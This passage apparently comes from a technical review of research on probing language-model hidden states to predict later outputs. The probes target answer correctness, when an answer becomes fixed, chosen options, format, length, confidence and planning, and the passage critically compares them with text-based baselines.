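The probe could get most of that score by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models tested, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a classifier given only a problem's difficulty group would have an AUROC of 0.77. Within the groups, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. After 32 tokens, it was 0.84 and 0.76. The first four tokens of a chain of thought are often a stock opening, so a reading at that point is probably similar to one taken before generation.

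The AUROC declined on later tokens, which David attributes to the changing set of problems. Only 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached 512 tokens, and most of those were for hard problems that the model got wrong.

The clearest rise comes from a reasoning model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the solutions to just 100 math problems.

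| Model | After the first reasoning step | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.686 | 0.852 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures come from 89 solutions, and the interval for the first step is 0.634 to 0.840. On another test of 200 problems, the probe on the complete solution scored 0.956. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the difference. For the distilled model, the rise of 0.166 probably comes late in the chain, because Bulut's probe on the same model was close to chance between 32 and 512 tokens.

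A word-frequency classifier on the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions scored only 0.590. Yuan and colleagues present this as evidence that the model detects its own errors before they show in the text. Problem difficulty is a simpler explanation for much of the gap between the classifier and the hidden-state probe, because the hidden state at the end of the first step also reflects the problem, which the classifier wasn't given.

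Their attempt to use the probe supports this reading. They sampled 12 solutions per problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong.

| Way of choosing among 12 solutions | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By probe score | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| A right answer exists among the 12 | 88% | 91% |

A probe that could recognize the right attempts at a problem should have come much closer to the last row. Among solutions to the same problem, the probe gave wrong ones higher error scores on average for four ordinary models, but each model had only 13 to 24 problems with both right and wrong solutions. For the distilled reasoning model, right solutions got higher error scores on average, but the difference was not significant.

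### Forty-eight tokens into the reasoning

Most of these tests do not establish whether the probe reads an answer already in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* excludes such answers. Its model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model gave four sampled answers to each logic question, which asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown given a set of facts and rules.

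The author read the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens, and dropped every answer that had stated a conclusion by then. The 48-token cutoff came from a rule that was fixed in advance and didn't use the labels. Of the 412 remaining test answers, only 45 were wrong.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Probabilities of the sampled tokens | 0.515 |
| Word and character frequencies | 0.641 |
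| Number of reasoning steps the question needs, and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Text, with a fine-tuned language model (DeBERTa) | 0.770 |

The probe's lead over token probabilities is large (0.243, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.365), but it shrinks against the difficulty measures and vanishes against DeBERTa, a strong model given the same text. The paper concludes that much of what the probe detects is also in the visible text. The comparison with DeBERTa is fragile, though. Some answers state a conclusion more than once, and when the author labeled each by its first stated conclusion instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777.

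A second test used 1,164 new questions and included difficulty in the baseline from the start. Token probabilities and question features together scored 0.681, hidden states alone scored 0.683, and everything combined scored 0.734.

This second test also gives a rough estimate of how much the first 48 generated tokens improve prediction beyond the prompt. The baseline plus the hidden state at the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.709. Adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens raised it to 0.758, a gain of 0.049 with an interval from 0.008 to 0.089.

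The author repeated the measurement at other cuts. The table shows how much the hidden states add to the baseline with question features, and how often the probe ranks the right answer above the wrong answer to the same question.

| Generated tokens read | Gain in AUROC over the baseline | Same-question pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.018 | 63% |
| 32 | 0.027 | 71% |
| 48 | 0.053 | 74% |
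| 64 | 0.052 | 71% |
| 96 | 0.038 | 68% |
| 128 | 0.093 | 61% |

The result for pairs at 48 tokens is based on 73 pairs and has an interval of 64% to 83%, above the 50% that a pre-generation probe always gets. But the probe was mostly detecting how early an answer reaches its conclusion, which can be detected about as well from word frequencies in the same tokens.

The effect may also be specific to the task. On GSM8K, the probe ordered 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On the logic questions, it ordered 57% of 102 pairs correctly for a closely related model that had not had the same final round of training. Both intervals included chance.

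### The sentence that fixes the answer

Another way to study timing is to ask when the model's answer stops changing, without regard to whether it is right. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this for three reasoning models on math, logic and science questions. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded p_i, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after i sentences. With p_0 the value without any reasoning and p_n the value after the full chain, they set a threshold halfway between them:

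τ = p_0 + ½ (p_n − p_0)

Each sentence then gets one of three labels:

| Label | Confidence | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| No guess | at or below τ | any |
| Mid-guess | above τ | differs from the final answer |
| Final guess | above τ | same as the final answer |

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_(i−1). In GPT-OSS-20B, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the answer tended to become fixed in a single sentence. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Probes read on the prompt predict GPT-OSS-20B's answer only weakly, which is consistent with its late boundary.

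To check that the text after the boundary has little effect, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, 27% and 72% of the answers stayed the same. The two conditions aren't quite equivalent, because when the researchers changed the early numbers, they also deleted the rest of the chain, which took away the model's chance to notice the error.

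Scalena and colleagues left out chains for problems the model got right without reasoning, so the boundary positions apply only to problems where reasoning mattered.

They next trained probes to recognize the boundary from hidden states. Each probe reads the last token of a sentence and of several earlier sentences, then predicts one of the three labels. It signals a commitment after two final-guess predictions in a row. The table shows the results on MATH problems.

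| Model | Signaled at or soon after the boundary | Signaled too early | Never signaled | Median share of tokens saved by stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 48% |

The probes were trained only on MATH, but they found the boundary in 69% to 99% of chains on the other three datasets. On MATH, stopping at the first final-guess prediction kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens.

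These probes predict whether the answer is final, not whether it is right. But once the answer is fixed, so is its correctness, so reasoning past that boundary can help a correctness probe only by making the outcome easier to read. Training correctness probes on both sides of the boundary would test this directly, but Scalena and colleagues trained none.

A probe can also predict success long before the model has an answer. Afzal and colleagues stopped Llama halfway through 100 solutions per dataset and asked for an immediate answer, which matched the final answer for 28 of the 100 Olympiad problems. Yet the probe's accuracy on that dataset was about 76% both before the first token and at the end. The probe must have been responding to the problem, or to the model's ability to solve it, rather than to an answer.

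That would also explain which errors such probes miss. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the whole chain of thought to predict correctness, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both model sizes. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77. At the end of the chain, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe still gave more than a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the wrong solutions that had become unrecoverable during the reasoning, compared with 47% of those that were still recoverable.

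A probe with a different training design reversed this order on the same hidden states, so the pattern depends on how the probe was trained. Finding the step where a solution went wrong was harder still, and no single probe did better than a rule that always picks a late step based only on the length of the chain.

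## Answer choice, format, length and confidence

Researchers can use the response alone, without knowing the correct answer, to label which option a model chose, whether it followed a requested format, how long it wrote and how confident it was. Probes on the last prompt token often predict the chosen option and the response length well, but they predict format and confidence for only a small share of prompts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from probes on the prompt, so it shows little about how much probes on response tokens would add.

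### Predicting the answer before the explanation

Ashok and May ran the broadest test. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short explanation and then its answer on 27 text classification datasets, which covered multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxic comments and fact checking. Ashok and May reduced every multiple-choice question to two options, the right one and a random wrong one. Each prompt ended with "Explanation:", and a linear probe used the colon's hidden state at layer 18 of 32 to predict the answer that would follow the explanation.

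The probe can decline to predict. It assigns a probability to each outcome and makes a prediction only if the highest probability is at least q. Ashok and May use validation data to find the lowest q for which

(confident predictions that match the model's behavior) / (all confident predictions) ≥ 0.9

If no q satisfies this, the probe never predicts. When it predicts, the system returns the predicted answer and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the model writes its explanation as usual.

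The approach draws on conformal prediction, a family of methods that bound a classifier's error rate. Ashok and May describe the bound as provable if the validation and test prompts come from the same source. But the lowest q that reaches 90% on validation data leaves no margin, so accuracy can fall below 90% on new prompts. In one of their format tests, only 84% of the confident predictions were right.

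### Coverage and consistency

Ashok and May report two numbers for each behavior. Coverage is the share of test prompts on which the probe makes a prediction. Consistency is the share of those predictions that match what the model then does. Suppose a probe predicts whether 1,000 replies will follow a format:

| Probe's highest probability | Prompts | Right predictions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
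| 0.9 or more | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Below 0.7 | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 718 | 71.8% |

With q at 0.9, the probe has a consistency of 94% and a coverage of 20%, but its accuracy on all prompts is only 71.8%. If 70% of the replies follow the format, a rule that always predicts success is almost as accurate. All 200 confident predictions could also be predictions of success, and the probe would then never confidently predict a failure.

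Coverage translates roughly into AUROC. Assume that two outcomes are equally common and that the probe's scores for them form bell curves of equal width. The coverage at a consistency of 90% is then:

| AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 24% |
| 0.85 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 70% |

Small differences in AUROC become large differences in coverage. This relationship doesn't hold when one outcome is much more common than the other, because always guessing the common outcome can then reach 90% accuracy across all prompts.

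### What the early answer saves

The paper's first version, from February 2025, and the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year both report that the probes cut the compute used for inference by 65% on average across the 27 datasets. The first version reports that accuracy rose by 0.46 points on average and fell by 1.34 points in the worst case. The later version describes the loss of accuracy as negligible.

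A gain in accuracy is surprising for a probe that only imitates the model. Ashok and May found that the model was more likely to be wrong on questions where the probe mispredicted its answer. When a question has two options and the model picks the wrong one, a probe that mispredicts the model's answer has picked the right one. If the probe and the model disagree on 100 two-option questions and the model is right on 50 of them, using the probe's answers leaves accuracy unchanged. The system's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the probe predicts the model.

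Sentiment and topic datasets have another weakness as evidence. The text to classify is in the prompt and the model usually labels it correctly, so a probe that detects the tone of a film review will predict the model's answer well even if it detects nothing about the model's decision. The first version compares the probes with random guessing and with full reasoning, but not with a classifier trained on the text.

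The multiple-choice questions are a better test. Consistency over all questions was 88% on ARC (grade-school science) and much lower on MedMCQA, MMLU (general knowledge) and questions about everyday physics. With the threshold, the probe covered 37% of multiple-choice questions on average. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough, and larger Llama models were easier to predict than smaller ones. Ashok and May report the same pattern for Mistral-7B and for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

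When the probes were trained and calibrated on other datasets for the same task, the average saving was 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. This suggests that a threshold set on one dataset can be too lenient on another.

### Abstention, jailbreaks, format and confidence

The first version also tests behaviors other than answer choice. Its prompts included instructions to refuse malicious requests, decline unanswerable questions or use a particular format, so the results may not apply to a model's default behavior.

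| What the probe predicts | Test prompts | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or complying with a request | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Answering or declining a question | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Answering or declining a question | KnownUnknown | 15% | over 90% |
| Following a JSON format | two of three question sets | over 8% | at least 84% |
| Following a JSON format | the third question set | 0% | no predictions |
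| High or low confidence | three question sets | typically about 4% | described as high |

The NeurIPS version emphasizes jailbreaking more and reports that an early warning system built on the probes reduced it by 91%. That figure alone doesn't show how many harmless requests the system also stopped.

Ashok and May found it harder to predict whether the model would give a short answer and a list of entities in JSON than whether it would write exactly three bullet points. For an operator who can wait for the reply, JSON failures may be the easier ones to detect. A reply that doesn't open with a brace has failed the JSON requirement at its first token, while a fourth bullet point appears only near the end. A simple text check can detect both failures without a probe.

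Ashok and May tested confidence in two ways. In one, the model had to state whether it was confident or unsure. In the other, they computed the answer's perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens it writes, and trained the probe to separate the quarter of answers with the highest perplexity from the quarter with the lowest. These groups are the same size, so the conversion to AUROC applies, and a coverage of 4% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73. Kossen and colleagues' probes for semantic entropy did somewhat better than that on many datasets. The low coverage may therefore be due as much to the 90% requirement as to a lack of information in the prompt's hidden state.

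### Timing within the prompt and the length of the output

Ashok and May also trained probes on every token of the prompt. On CosmoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, probes on the first quarter of the question tokens were near chance. Consistency then rose steadily and jumped at the final tokens. Some of the rise is unavoidable, because no probe can predict the chosen letter before the prompt has listed the options. The jump resembles what Zhao and colleagues found for refusal at the closing template tokens. The early probes were much less accurate than the later ones but slightly more confident, so a confidence threshold would not guard against reading a probe too early.

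Longer outputs were only slightly harder to predict. Consistency had a correlation of −0.061 with the number of output tokens, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, and −0.004 with the number of input tokens. The math results from Lugoloobi and colleagues are much stronger evidence that long outputs weaken an early prediction.

### Wrong options

In the first version, Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would choose the wrong option, but accuracy was near chance throughout. They argue that a linear probe can use only what the hidden state already encodes well, and that detecting an error requires knowledge the model lacks.

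Other studies do find a signal for correctness before generation. The correctness direction from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked on several kinds of factual question, and the signal was strongest in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, but those questions had no listed options. On MedMCQA, which Ashok and May also used, Alkiek and colleagues' pre-generation probe had an AUROC of 0.611. A probe that weak classifies about 58% of answers correctly when right and wrong answers are equally common, and that accuracy could easily be mistaken for chance.

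Two-option questions may also be hard for a linear probe. Suppose the hidden state encodes both which option is right and which one the model will choose. The label depends on whether the two differ, which no weighted sum of them can capture. A linear probe can then succeed only if the hidden state also encodes something like confidence. The failure is best taken as a result about linear probes on two-option questions, since evidence from open questions contradicts any broader claim.

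### Length, story characters and response planning

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested whether the prompt's hidden states predict properties of the whole response. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base versions of the same models, all with greedy decoding. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and they predicted six properties:

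- the response's length in tokens
- the number of steps in a math solution
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose after a short explanation
- whether its answer would be right
- whether its stance on a factual claim would match the facts

Dong and colleagues call the fifth property "answer confidence", but the labels come from an answer key, so the probe predicts correctness. It did better than chance on MedMCQA and ARC, two of the datasets on which Ashok and May's probes failed.

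The story test included only each model's four most common animals, in equal numbers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. It excluded continuations that named an animal in the first two words, because a probe could predict those from the model's next-token scores.

The probes predicted all six properties to some degree. Predicted length correlated strongly with actual length in the chat models and more weakly in the base models, and accuracy on the classification tasks was above chance in both. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another dataset for the same task, though less accurately. Within a model family, larger models were easier to predict. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their own response length. The base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and most chat models' estimates were only slightly better and much worse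 than the probes' predictions.

The study compares the probes with random guessing but not with a text classifier, even though a question such as "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" clearly invites a longer reply than a request for a date. Dong and colleagues enlarged their datasets by cutting responses several tokens before the revealing word and storing the hidden state at the cut. The main scores appear to combine these examples with readings from the prompt, so they may overstate what a probe can predict before the model generates its first token.

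Dong and colleagues then applied the trained probes at evenly spaced points in the response to predict the animal in the story and whether the MedMCQA answer would be correct. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They propose that the model first forms an outline of the response, then focuses on the next few tokens, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear.

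The way they trained the probes could produce the same curve, because they did not train a new probe for each point. If most of the cuts fell shortly before the revealing word, the probes were trained mostly on examples from the two ends of the response. Orgad and colleagues found a similar dip for correctness when they chose a layer separately for each position, so part of the dip is probably real, but a fixed probe can't show how large that part is.

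### Looking ahead to particular words

In ordinary text, probes can't predict particular words well ahead of time, though they should be able to if the model planned its whole response in advance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on 1,000 passages of general text to predict the token the model would write k places later. Accuracy fell as k grew, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

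Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and trained probes on the line break after it to predict the word that would end the second line. That word came eight tokens later on average, and the probes predicted it far better than probes on general text predicted the token eight positions ahead.

They also did better than probes on the first generated token. The lead rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was too small to distinguish from noise. These figures are exaggerated because they come from the layer with the largest lead, but in the largest models, reading one generated token probably did make predictions worse.

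A probe can predict the rhyme even if the model has no plan, because the prompt contains the word "fright" and a hidden state that carries its sound narrows the ending to words like "night". Ma and Rui tested whether the models use the information at the line break by replacing its hidden state with one from a prompt that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme, with an interval from 48% to 78%. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, although replacing the state of the rhyme word itself usually worked. Most of the models evidently retrieve the rhyme from "fright" when they generate the ending.

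A probe can predict a word from a hidden state that plays no part in producing it. An accurate early probe therefore doesn't prove that the model's answer is already decided, though this doesn't matter to an operator who only wants the prediction.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, reached a compatible result without probes. They compressed blocks of hidden states into a small set of codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. When a task required looking far ahead, the states before the output shared information with tokens well beyond the next one. In text governed by local syntax, they shared information mostly with the next token. The researchers avoided probes because a probe's score also depends on its capacity and the difficulty of the target.

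Even a probe on generated tokens may give little advance warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studies repetition loops, where a model keeps writing the same passage. For Apertus and Llama models, the probes raised an alarm before the loop began in more than half of the looping responses, well above the rate for random alarms. For Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the loops, but they flagged the tokens just before a loop no more often than earlier ones. Most of these detections must therefore have come after the loop began or from alarms unrelated to the approaching loop.

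### Ranking by how early a probe can predict them

| Property | Earliest useful prediction | What the ranking rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or complying, when the prompt sets the rule | last prompt token, for most requests | 83% coverage on one dataset; the balance of outcomes matters |
| Chosen option or class after a short explanation | last prompt token on easy tasks | 27 datasets, mainly one model, no text classifier |
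| Response length | last prompt token, as a rough ordering | eight small models, greedy decoding, no text classifier |
| A word constrained by the task, such as a rhyme | last prompt token | strong for rhyme in large models; above chance for story animals |
| Declining an unanswerable question | last prompt token, for 15% to 44% of questions | two datasets, one model |
| JSON format | last prompt token, for few prompts | three question sets, one of which allowed no predictions |
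| Confidence | last prompt token, for about 4% of prompts | two measures; semantic entropy suggests a higher rank |
| Repetition loop | shortly before it begins, in some models | three model families, one of which gave no early signal |
| A particular word in ordinary text | fewer than eight tokens ahead | linear probes on three large models |

The order in the middle is uncertain because the studies use measures with no common scale: coverage at a fixed consistency, the correlation between predicted and actual length, and accuracy above chance. No study has tested all of the properties on the same responses.

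Of the four, answer choice is the most likely to become harder to predict early when models reason at length. Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's answer becomes fixed late and that probes on the prompt predict it only weakly. Operators who rely on early answer prediction should therefore measure its accuracy again for each reasoning setting.
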